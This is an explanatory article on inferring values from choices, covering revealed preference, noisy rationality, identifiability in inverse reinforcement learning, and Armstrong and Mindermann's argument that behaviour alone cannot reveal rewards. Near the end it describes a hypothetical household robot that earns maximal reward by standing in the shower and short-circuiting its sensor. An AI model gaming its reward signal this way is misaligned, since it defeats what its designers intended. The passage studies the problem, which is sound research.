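# Identifying Human Values from Choices, and Limits on the Number of Hidden Motivations

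## Choices, values and what it means to identify or refute

Economists and machine-learning researchers both try to infer what people value from what they choose. In economics the practice goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on revealed preference, and one of its main uses is to predict how people will respond to taxes, prices or rules they have not yet faced. In machine learning the aim is usually to give a robot or program goals that nobody has managed to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and describe what they believe is the largest published application. A team used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and then used the estimate to recommend better routes.

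Most of these methods assume that a single set of values lies behind a person's choices, but many people seem to have more than one. Someone who wants both to save money and to eat well may act on the first wish on Monday and the second on Friday, while an observer sees only what they buy. A theory can allow for this by including several hidden motivations, meaning anything unobserved that ranks the options and helps produce the choices. However, different sets of motivations may explain the same choices equally well, so an observer can't tell from the choices which set is right. And if a theorist may add another motivation whenever a choice doesn't fit, no choice can refute the theory, which is why some researchers argue for limiting the number of motivations.

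### Menus, rankings and a diner

A menu is the set of options someone chooses from. A choice function records the one option a person takes from each menu. A ranking orders all the options from best to worst, without ties. It rationalizes the choices if the person always takes the highest-ranked option on the menu.

Whether any such ranking exists depends on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that a person who chooses an option from a menu also chooses it from every smaller menu that contains it. Under IIA, someone who chooses tea over coffee and juice must still choose tea when the juice has run out. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, start from the standard result that if the record covers every menu of options from a finite set, a single ranking rationalizes the choices exactly when IIA holds.

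If a person's choices follow a ranking, the best option on a large menu is also the best on any smaller menu that includes it, so IIA holds. Conversely, if IIA holds, we can build a ranking from the two-option menus by placing tea above coffee if the person takes tea from that pair. This could fail only if the pairs ran in a circle, with tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. But the person takes some drink from the three-drink menu, and by IIA they also take it from both of its pairs, so the pairs can't form a circle. The proof needs the three-drink menu because an observer who saw only the pairs could record the full circle without any breach of IIA, and no ranking would fit it.

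With three options there are 24 possible choice functions (two possible choices from each of the three pairs and three from the full menu) but only six rankings, so the hypothesis that a single ranking explains all the choices excludes 18 of the 24.

The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described the best-known violation in 1957. In Kalai and colleagues' version, a restaurant customer orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the three dishes fits both choices, because he would have to rank chicken above steak for the first and below it for the second.

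He may have made a mistake. In that case he has one ranking, and one of his two orders goes against it. We can't tell which from the orders alone, because he could prefer steak and have once ordered chicken by accident, or the reverse.

He may also have a second motivation. Kalai and colleagues show that two rankings, which they call rationales, are enough to explain his choices. He would use one with steak on top for menus that include frog's legs, and one with chicken on top for the rest. We can't tell from his choices what these rankings stand for. They might be thrift on ordinary evenings and indulgence on special ones.

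Luce and Raiffa meant instead that the menu gives the customer information. In Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu's retelling (*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, 2009), the customer knows from experience that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and that a mediocre kitchen will ruin a steak. He always prefers good steak to chicken and chicken to bad steak. The longer menu changes only what he believes about the steak.

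Bhattacharyya and colleagues contrast this with a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple, but would take an apple if there were two, because politeness forbids taking the last fruit of its kind. The diner's concern, the quality of the steak, makes sense without mentioning the menu, but the guest's concern doesn't make sense without mentioning the tray, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is there.

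Describing the options more finely, as "steak in a good restaurant" or "the last apple", can restore consistency in both cases. But if every dish counts as a new option whenever the menu changes, no option appears on two menus, and no one can violate IIA. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore require the analyst to specify when choosing an option from one menu is the same act as choosing it from another. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, drew the stronger conclusion that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to objectives, values or norms outside the choices themselves. That seems right when consistency is a standard of rationality. When IIA is instead a hypothesis about what people will do, the analyst only needs to settle the descriptions before looking at the data.

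### Rewards, policies and noisy choosers

Machine-learning researchers describe the same problem in other words. Take a commuter who can cycle or catch the bus, on mornings that are either dry or wet. A reward function gives a number to each situation and action, standing for how much the commuter values it:

| | Cycle | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Dry morning | 3 | 1 |
| Wet morning | 0 | 2 |

A policy describes what the commuter does in each situation, for example cycling when it is dry and taking the bus when it is wet. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including any errors and biases in that process. A faultless planner picks the action with the larger reward in each situation, which produces the policy just described. A planner ruled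 by habit might turn the same reward function into a policy of taking the bus every morning. When actions have delayed effects, a faultless planner also counts future rewards, usually giving later ones less weight.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this process by inferring the reward function from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the basic version, in which the observer knows the environment, assumes that the agent behaves optimally and asks which reward function would make the observed policy optimal. The optimality assumption matters a good deal. If the commuter takes the bus every morning, they could be a faultless planner who likes buses, or they could be acting out of habit and would be happier cycling on dry days. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with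 a policy when the planner, applied to the reward function, yields that policy, and they prove how far this ambiguity extends.

Real people do not do the same thing every time, so most methods replace the faultless planner with noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. A noisily rational person chooses better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in their value:

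P(a) = exp(β·v(a)) / Σ exp(β·v(b))

Here v(a) is the value of option a, the sum runs over all available options b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. When β is 1, the commuter in the table cycles on 88% of dry mornings. The choice approaches a coin toss as β falls towards zero and approaches certainty as β grows.

The formula can be interpreted in two ways. Many IRL researchers treat the variation as imperfect choice. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, derive the same probabilities by assuming a person who never errs but responds to temporary circumstances the observer cannot see, such as a sore knee or a parcel to carry. Both interpretations predict the same choice frequencies, but they differ on whether the commuter who took the bus on a fine day made a mistake, the same question that the diner's orders left unresolved.

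A related method, preference learning, starts from comparisons. People see two options, often two answers written by a language model, and say which is better; a program then looks for a reward function that would account for their verdicts. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

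The function σ is the logistic function, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. If the rewards are equal, each option is chosen 50% of the time. The option with the higher reward is chosen 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 88% if it is 2. This model is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. The probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so raising every reward by the same amount doesn't change them. The differences also add up, so if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, under this model they must prefer A to C 88% of the time.

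### What it means to identify and to refute

Econometricians call two explanations observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution for ideal data, meaning unlimited choices recorded without error. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a model as identifiable when no two distinct explanations in it are observationally equivalent. If a model is not identifiable, no estimator working from the data alone can tell its equivalent explanations apart, however much data it has, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes for rewards.

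Taken literally, the definition is too strict for values, because some reward functions differ only in notation. Amin and Singh compare this to counting the same money in dollars or in cents. Here, a motivation is identifiable if ideal data fix it uniquely, apart from differences that do not matter. It is partially identifiable if the data rule out some candidates but leave several that differ in ways that matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the remaining ambiguity as harmless when every remaining reward function leads to the same result in the intended use. Data may therefore identify a reward function well enough to choose tomorrow's route, but not well enough to decide whom a new road would benefit.

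A hypothesis as a whole is falsifiable if it rules out at least some possible data; economists say that it has testable implications. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya point out that nobody can test utility maximization, a hypothesis about hidden motivations, by trying utility functions one at a time, because there are infinitely many and the failure of any finite number leaves the rest. A condition such as IIA avoids this search because it refers only to recorded choices. It prohibits taking steak from one menu and rejecting it on a smaller menu that still offers it. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* proves that prohibitions of this general form, which rule out certain combinations of observations, capture exactly the part of a theory that data could contradict.

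The diner's two choices refute the single-ranking hypothesis, but one choice can never refute it, because some ranking always puts the chosen option on top. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) measures theories by the largest sample at which they are still "never falsifiable".

A hypothesis can be falsifiable even if its parameters are not identifiable. Suppose Ann and Bob are both noisily rational, each with an unknown β. Ann values A above B by 1 and has a β of 2, while Bob values A above B by 2 and has a β of 1. Their choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value, which is 2 for both, so each picks A over B 88% of the time. If all of Bob's value differences are twice Ann's, their probabilities match on every menu. Even ideal choice data therefore cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences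 from a careless one with strong preferences, and that difference matters to anyone deciding which of them should get the last A. The data can still refute the hypothesis that Ann is noisily rational. If she picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the hypothesis implies that she picks A over C 88% of the time, whatever her β, so a figure of 60% would refute it.

A reward can also be identifiable when no observed choice rate could refute the hypothesis. Suppose an observer watches only dry mornings, fixes β at 1 and sets the reward of the bus at zero by convention. A cycling rate of 73% then gives cycling a reward of about 1, and a rate of 88% gives it about 2. Every rate between 0 and 100% gives exactly one reward, so the hypothesis can fit any of them. Rawat and Rust describe the general case, in which the analyst assumes the reward of one action in every situation and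 is left with as many unknown rewards as there are free choice probabilities. They warn that if the assumed rewards are wrong, the estimates will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

A hypothesis that fits every possible dataset is not falsifiable, even if it is true. Suppose someone claims that the diner always follows one of his rankings, and may have as many as the facts require. Three rankings, each with a different dish on top, will explain any order from any menu, so nothing he orders could refute the claim. This is why Kalai and colleagues judge such an explanation by the smallest number of rankings needed to account for the choices.

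### One person with several motivations, or several types of people

The diner places both orders himself, but much of the data in economics and machine learning consists of a few choices from each of many people. In such data, choices that seem to conflict may come from different people. A type is a group of people in a population who have the same motivations.

Suppose people compare three answers, A, B and C. A third of them rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. In the pooled data, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no single reward function can produce this cycle. Yet each person has a single ranking and satisfies IIA, so an analyst who treated the pool as one person would infer an inner conflict that nobody has. The obvious way to tell the two situations apart is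 to observe repeated choices by the same individuals. The situations also differ in kind, because one person with several motivations has to combine them by some rule to settle on a single option each time, whereas a population of types never has to agree.

Identifying the types is itself hard. If half a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, although nobody in this second population has A as their favourite. Raheja and Pochhi report a general result: when annotators differ, pairwise comparisons do not identify the distribution of preferences, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary. For economists' data, *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) allows any distribution of preferences and similarly finds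 that a finite set of choice probabilities need not identify it.

### Predicting choices and knowing values

An observer could predict what the commuter does every morning and still not know whether the commuter likes the bus. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the observer already knows the whole policy, so further watching adds nothing, and the observer still has to choose among the planners and reward functions compatible with that policy.

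This does no harm when only the prediction matters, as it does for a transport company deciding how many seats to provide next week. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that an inferred preference for staying at home may instead reflect childcare or a lack of usable transport. That preference would predict a parent's trips well under present conditions, but it would be a poor guide to whether a new bus line would improve the parent's life.

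Values also matter for predicting behaviour when conditions change. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past behaviour alone is a poor guide to the effect of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the market under others. These forecasts depend on having the right preferences, since two reward functions that match current behaviour equally well can predict different responses to a new tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly cautions that, although training a language model on people's comparisons can make it useful, the learned reward measures their welfare only if there is a separate reason to interpret it that way.

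## The view that values can be recovered once the way people choose is known

Some researchers treat the ambiguity of values as a solvable technical problem. They think an observer who knows how a person turns values into choices can work out exactly which reward functions remain possible, then look for observations that narrow them down. Economists who study sequences of decisions reached a similar position before machine-learning researchers did. The case is strongest for a noisily rational person with a single, stable reward function.

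### Why one policy fits many rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL to machine learning in 2000, started with a faultless planner. In Amin and Singh's restatement of their theorem, a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when every action a satisfies

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each situation, or state. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent collects by following the policy from each state. The inequality therefore means the agent never gains by taking action a once and then going back to the policy.

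If R is zero everywhere, or any other constant, the inequality holds for every policy, because an agent that receives the same reward whatever it does can't do better by changing its behaviour. For a given policy, many non-constant rewards usually satisfy it too. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that makes the observed actions beat their alternatives by the widest margin, with a preference for rewards that are zero in most states. This is a rule of thumb, and the observed behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to another.

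Amin and Singh argue that part of this ambiguity is only a choice of units, like dollars or cents, and that new observations can remove much of the rest. Multiplying a perfect planner's rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change its behaviour in any possible environment. They call this kind of ambiguity representational unidentifiability.

What they call experimental unidentifiability is a real gap in the evidence. They describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a square y may also be rewarding, but less so, and the agent has never had to give up anything at x to reach it. A different maze can show which explanation is right. If the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, then y must be worth something, and the distances roughly indicate how much.

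An observer who can design any environment needs few of them to recover an agent's values. Amin and Singh's method first makes the agent choose between two states at a time until the best and worst are known. It then lets the agent either stay in a third state or gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is about to switch. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. A single environment can leave much about the values undecided. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1, the best estimate from one maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

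No series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, since an indifferent agent might do anything, including what the observer saw. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to identify the reward only when it is not constant. This exemption seems fair, because people rarely act very regularly for no reason.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extends the idea to a person who performs many tasks. The paper splits the reward into a known part that belongs to the task, such as completing a parallel park, and an unknown part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. Because the known part has fixed units, rescaling the unknown part would change behaviour, so only an added constant stays undetermined. If the learner chooses the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

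If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may never find the reward, because the same task might come up every day. However, Amin and colleagues prove that a learner that asks for a demonstration after each serious mistake will make at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of unknown reward values and ε is the loss that counts as serious. The number is limited because each mistake rules out a share of the remaining possible rewards. This guarantee may be enough for an assistant that only has to act as its user would.

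### What noisy choices reveal

A faultless planner shows which action is best but not by how much. Noise supplies the missing information, because a noisily rational person's frequencies depend on the size of the difference. Suppose someone picks A over B 80% of the time, and the choice has no later consequences. Writing λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means noisier choices, we get

r(A) − r(B) = λ ln(0.80/0.20) = λ ln 4

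Choices can't separate λ from the scale of the rewards, so λ is set to 1 by convention. An 80/20 split then occurs only if the gap between the rewards is about 1.39. The rewards are therefore known except for a constant added to all of them.

Matters get harder when an action changes what happens next, because the person then weighs its immediate reward together with the prospects it opens. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse this case. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, counting everything the person can expect from there on. A noisily rational person takes action a with probability

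π(a|s) = exp((r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)) / λ)

Here s' is the next state, and E[V(s')] is its expected value given the current state and action. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

With enough data, the observer knows the choice probabilities π(a|s) and the probabilities of moving from state to state, and λ and γ are assumed to be known. The observer does not know V, and the central theorem of Cao and colleagues is that the behaviour does not constrain it. If any function v is substituted for V, the formula gives a reward function for which a noisily rational person would follow exactly the observed policy and value each state s at v(s). Every reward function compatible with the policy has this form.

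For example, suppose someone decides each evening whether to go out or stay in. Going out leaves them tired the next day, and staying in leaves them rested. They go out on 80% of evenings when they are rested and 50% of evenings when they are tired. The table gives two of the reward functions that fit these choices when λ is 1 and γ is 0.5.

| State and action | Observed frequency | Reward if v is 0 in both states | Reward if v is 2 when rested and 0 when tired |
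|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, go out | 80% | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| Rested, stay in | 20% | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Tired, go out | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Tired, stay in | 50% | −0.69 | −1.69 |

In the third column, a tired person enjoys staying in and going out equally and splits their time between them. In the fourth, the same person much prefers going out, by one unit of reward. They stay in half the time only because being rested tomorrow is worth 2 units, which at a discount factor of 0.5 is worth 1 unit today and offsets the difference. The columns describe different preferences, and we couldn't tell which is right by observing any number of ordinary evenings.

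Choices don't reveal v because its contributions cancel over time. Each evening's reward gains v(s) for the current state and loses γv(s') for the next one. The next evening's reward gains v(s'), which is discounted by γ and so cancels the earlier loss. Over the whole sequence, only v of the starting state remains, and the person can no longer influence that. Ng and two colleagues described such additions in 1999 as potential shaping, a way to change an artificial agent's rewards without changing its optimal behaviour. A programmer can use this property to speed up training, but it makes rewards harder for an observer to infer.

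With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. In the example, there are four rewards, two observed probabilities and two free values of v. Raising both values of v equally only adds a constant to the rewards, so the only ambiguity that matters is the difference between v when rested and v when tired.

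### Using a second environment to find v

Observers can find that number if they see choices based on the same rewards under other conditions. Suppose the person has a flatmate with identical rewards but a discount factor of zero, so the flatmate gives no weight to tomorrow and chooses on immediate rewards alone. The flatmate goes out on 50% of tired evenings if the third column of the table is right, and on 73% if the fourth is right.

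A change in the environment can have the same effect. If building work next door wakes the original person at five every morning, they will be tired tomorrow whether or not they stay in tonight, so their choices again show the immediate gap.

Cao and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Take two decision problems with the same states, actions and rewards but different discount factors, different chances of moving between states, or both. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

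w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')]

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second problem. In plain terms, no shift in rewards that is invisible in one problem is also invisible in the other, apart from adding a constant. If the pair meets this condition, then the two policies together fix the reward function up to a constant, or else no reward function fits both.

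The evenings example meets the condition whenever the two discount factors, γ and γ̃, differ. For the choice between going out and staying in, the equation requires γ times the difference in w between rested and tired to equal γ̃ times the corresponding difference in w̃. Between rested and tired evenings, it requires the two differences to be equal. Both requirements can hold only if the differences are zero.

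The theorem also makes it possible to refute the hypothesis of a single reward function, which was not possible with one environment. With the flatmate included, the rewards have to satisfy more equations than there are unknowns. If the flatmate goes out on 73% of tired evenings, a shared reward function implies that they go out on 92% of rested ones. If they went out on 80% instead, either the two people would have different rewards or one of the other assumptions would be false. An analyst who was free to give either person a second motivation could explain away the 80%.

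The condition fails when people's actions have no effect on what comes next. The commuter in the previous section can't change the weather, so adding 10 to both rewards for wet mornings wouldn't change their choices, whatever the discount factor or climate. We would learn which transport they prefer in the rain, but not whether they mind the rain. To find that out, we would have to watch them in a situation where they could affect how much rain they face, for instance by moving to a drier town.

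The condition may be only barely met when the two environments are nearly alike, and small errors in the estimated frequencies then cause large errors in v. Cao and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the result depends mainly on how well the two environments distinguish between the candidates, so an observer who can choose the environments should pick two that differ strongly.

A deadline can take the place of the second environment. On their last evening in town, a person doesn't have to consider how their choices will affect later days there, as they did a week earlier. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour at different distances from the deadline can identify the rewards up to a constant, if the rewards stay the same throughout and the observer knows what the person gets at the end. The actions must also be varied enough, and the person must be able to reach every state.

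Another approach is to assume that rewards depend on the state and not on the action. This removes many of the unknowns, and Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions under which only a constant remains undetermined. The assumption is strong, and data can refute it. In the evenings example, where the next state depends only on the action, it implies that the person goes out equally often whether rested or tired, but the observed rates are 80% and 50%. Adversarial IRL, a popular method introduced in 2017, relies on this assumption. It trains a program to tell the expert's actions from an imitator's and tries to extract the reward from that program. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that the method recovers the reward only if several further conditions hold, including that actions have deterministic outcomes and that training reaches its exact optimum. Otherwise,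 the method learns the expert's choice probabilities and nothing more about the reward.

### Fixing v by convention

Economists met the same problem in models of dynamic discrete choice, in which people make a series of decisions and each decision affects later ones. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a shift of the kind just described. The usual remedy is the one Rawat and Rust describe, assuming the reward of one action in every state, often zero. Kang calls it the anchor action and sets out why this is enough. At the anchor action the reward is known, so the formula for r becomes an equation for V alone:

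V(s) = γE[V(s')] − λ log π(anchor|s)

Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution. Once V is known, the formula gives all the other rewards.

If staying in is the anchor, its reward is zero whether the person is rested or tired. Staying in leads to being rested, so V(rested) = 0.5 × V(rested) + ln 5, and V(rested) is about 3.22. V(tired) is then 2.30. The reward for going out is 1.84 when rested and 0.46 when tired, so on this account a tired person would rather go out.

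If going out is the anchor instead, the same calculation makes staying in worth −1.15 when rested and 0.23 when tired, so a tired person would rather stay in. Both reward functions reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, but they imply different things about what a tired person enjoys.

The most serious objection to treating the problem as solved is that a normalization selects one of the compatible reward functions, with no guarantee that it is the true one. Kang describes the anchor as a normalization and not a restriction, which is correct as far as fit goes. But setting the reward of staying in to zero in both states implies that a quiet evening is equally pleasant for a rested and a tired person, which may well be false.

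In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the reward function remains ambiguous unless the analyst adds a further criterion. They choose the compatible reward function with the smallest average square, weighted towards the states and actions that occur more often. There is always exactly one such function, which they call a "canonical representative" of the compatible rewards. The advantages of this choice are mathematical conveniences, chiefly that errors in the estimated policy don't grow much when the reward is calculated from it.

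The better reply to the objection is that many practical questions have the same answer under every compatible reward function. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) set v = 0, the simplest choice, which makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the choice probability. They call this a pseudo-reward and do not suggest that it is what the person feels, but they prove that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The hidden v adds the same starting amount to the value of every policy, so it cancels when two policies are compared.

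In the example, suppose a rested person could commit to going out every evening or to staying in every evening. With v at zero, going out every evening is worth −0.92 in total and staying in every evening −3.22. With v at 2 for rested, the totals are 1.08 and −1.22. Going out is better by 2.30 in both cases. An adviser could therefore tell this person which habit serves them better without knowing whether they enjoy going out when tired. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the same holds for some changes an outsider might impose, such as removing an option from a platform or a treatment from a list.

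The result does not extend to a new environment, such as the one the building work creates, where it matters which of the reward functions is true. An analyst can still identify the true one if outside evidence supports the normalization. Van der Laan and colleagues let the analyst fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, with the anchor action as a special case, and they suggest taking that average from other data in which rewards were observed. In some settings, doing nothing might reasonably be assigned a reward of zero. The normalization is then a factual claim, and the recovered reward is as trustworthy as the evidence for it.

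### How much data it takes

The theorems so far assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. Several recent papers study how fast estimates improve when the observer has only a limited record. This rate depends heavily on how much structure the reward has.

Belomestny and colleagues assume little beyond smoothness. If d numbers describe each state and the value of an action changes at most in proportion to the distance between states, the squared error of their estimate shrinks roughly as N^(−2/(2+d)), where N is the number of recorded choices. Halving the squared error then takes about three times as much data with one number per state and 64 times as much with ten. They also prove that no method can improve on this power of N, even if v is known, so the difficulty comes from learning the policy and not from the ambiguity of rewards.

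Values are much easier to recover if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the time, hills and scenery of a route. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error in the weights then falls in inverse proportion to the number of complete demonstrations. When each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct, no method can do substantially better. The result requires that every change in the weights would change behaviour. Otherwise, the method can still estimate the combinations of weights that behaviour does reflect. The guarantee also covers the case where no set of weights is correct, but the estimates then approach the best-fitting weights, which may not describe anything the person values.

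### What the observer has to know already

These results depend on the person having one reward function that stays the same while their circumstances change. The flatmate was useful only because we assumed both people wanted the same things. The building work was useful only if it changed nothing except how tired the person would be tomorrow, but drilling next door may also make an evening at home less pleasant. In practice, an event large enough to distinguish two reward functions may also change the rewards. Amin and Singh's artificial mazes avoid this problem because the experimenter can move the walls without changing the rewards of the squares.

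The observer must also know the environment as the person sees it. Suppose the person wrongly believes that staying in does nothing for tomorrow's energy. Their even split on tired evenings would then mean they enjoy both options equally. An observer who used the true probabilities and a correct v would conclude that the person enjoys going out more.

Finally, the observer must know the planner, including the discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as given, because estimating it from choices takes further assumptions or data. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume that the person ignores the future altogether. In the evenings example, such a method would return the third column of the table whatever the person enjoyed. The theorems offer no way to detect this mistake from the same choices.

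## The view that behaviour cannot reveal values without added assumptions

The results in the last section depend on the observer knowing how a person turns values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer who doesn't know this can learn nothing about the person's reward function from behaviour alone, however much of it they see. They add that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation that fits, does not help. The first claim has a one-line proof. They prove only part of the second, and most of the disagreement is about the rest.

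### A planner for every reward

In their model, a person is a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. The planner p returns a policy for any reward function, not only the person's own. The observer knows the person's whole policy π and has to pick the right pair from the compatible ones, those for which p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair is compatible. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that returns π for at least one reward function belongs to a compatible pair. The faultless planner is never ruled out, because π is optimal under a reward for doing exactly what π prescribes.

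The same construction works for every policy, so no behaviour could refute the hypothesis that a person has some planner and some reward function. If the planner is unspecified, behaviour also cannot identify the person's values.

Watching the person in new environments does not help. The flatmate and the building work in the last section were informative because the observer assumed one known planner throughout. Without that assumption, the observer can attribute any surprising choice to the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two, which experiments need not remove even in principle.

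### Five explanations of one commuter

Suppose the commuter takes the bus every morning, wet or dry. A friend explains that the commuter would enjoy cycling more than the bus on dry days but takes the bus out of habit, and would switch only for a gain of at least 3 units. The first row of the table gives this explanation, and the other rows give four more that fit the same behaviour.

| Explanation | How the planner chooses | Dry morning: cycle / bus | Wet morning: cycle / bus | Best policy according to the rewards |
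|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Bus, unless cycling is better by 3 or more | 3 / 1 | 0 / 2 | Cycle when dry, bus when wet |
| Habit, signs flipped | Bus, unless cycling is worse by 3 or more | −3 / −1 | 0 / −2 | Bus when dry, cycle when wet |
| Indifferent | Bus, whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | The larger immediate reward | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Always bus |
| Anti-greedy | The smaller immediate reward | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | Always cycle |

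Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. Each is built from the policy alone, so the same construction works for any agent. The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, and they pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy pair uses a reward function R_π that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, so a planner that takes the largest immediate reward follows π exactly. The anti-greedy pair negates these rewards and uses a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward.

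The second row is an instance of a more general trick. For any planner p, they define a reversed planner −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Applying −p to −R gives p(−(−R)), which is p(R). The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore always produce the same behaviour, although they describe people who want opposite things.

The commuter's behaviour each morning fits all five rows equally well, and every possible policy is optimal under at least one of the rewards in those rows. Someone who wanted to help the commuter could not tell from the behaviour whether to pump up the bicycle tyres or renew the bus pass.

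### How much a helper can lose

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned under the true reward function and what the helper's policy did earn. They borrow a theorem that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. For any policy π that the helper might follow,

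max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could incur.

Suppose a helper has to reserve either a bicycle or a bus seat for the commuter on each of ten dry mornings. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, but the helper doesn't know which is right. Reserving a bicycle k times loses 10 − k if the commuter prefers cycling and k if the commuter prefers the bus. The two losses add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5, half of what the worst possible plan loses.

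The general proof uses the same idea. Everitt and colleagues study a robot whose reward sensor may be faulty, with true rewards between 0 and 1. For every reward function R, some fault would make R and 1 − R look identical to the robot. Let G be what the robot earns under R over t steps, and let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn under R. The rewards under R and 1 − R add up to 1 at each step, so the robot earns t − G under 1 − R, where the best policy would earn t − m. Its regret is therefore M − G under R and G − m under 1 − R. These sum to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more, and the bound follows by choosing the R for which M − m is largest.

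They illustrate this with a household robot that gets the maximum sensor reading when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits the sensor. The designers would say the shower reading is wrong and the reading for baking cakes is right. But if any fault is possible, the cake reading may be the wrong one, and the robot cannot tell which is wrong. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the planner replaces the fault as what stands between the true reward and what the observer sees.

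The theorem concerns the worst case and assigns no probabilities to the reward functions, so it does not predict that a helper will actually lose half of what is at stake. Judging by the worst case also leads to the strange conclusion that tossing a coin every morning is safer than copying the commuter. If the anti-greedy explanation is true, a helper that copies the commuter and always reserves the bus loses everything, whereas one that tosses a coin loses only half on average. Nobody would choose the coin in practice, because nobody gives the anti-greedy explanation serious weight.

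Discarding most of the candidates is not enough to avoid the bound, though. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for any sufficiently rich set of reward functions, measuring loss as a share of the attainable value. Its simplest example has two states and two candidates, each rewarding a different state. The best an agent can do is alternate between the states, which loses half the attainable value under either candidate.

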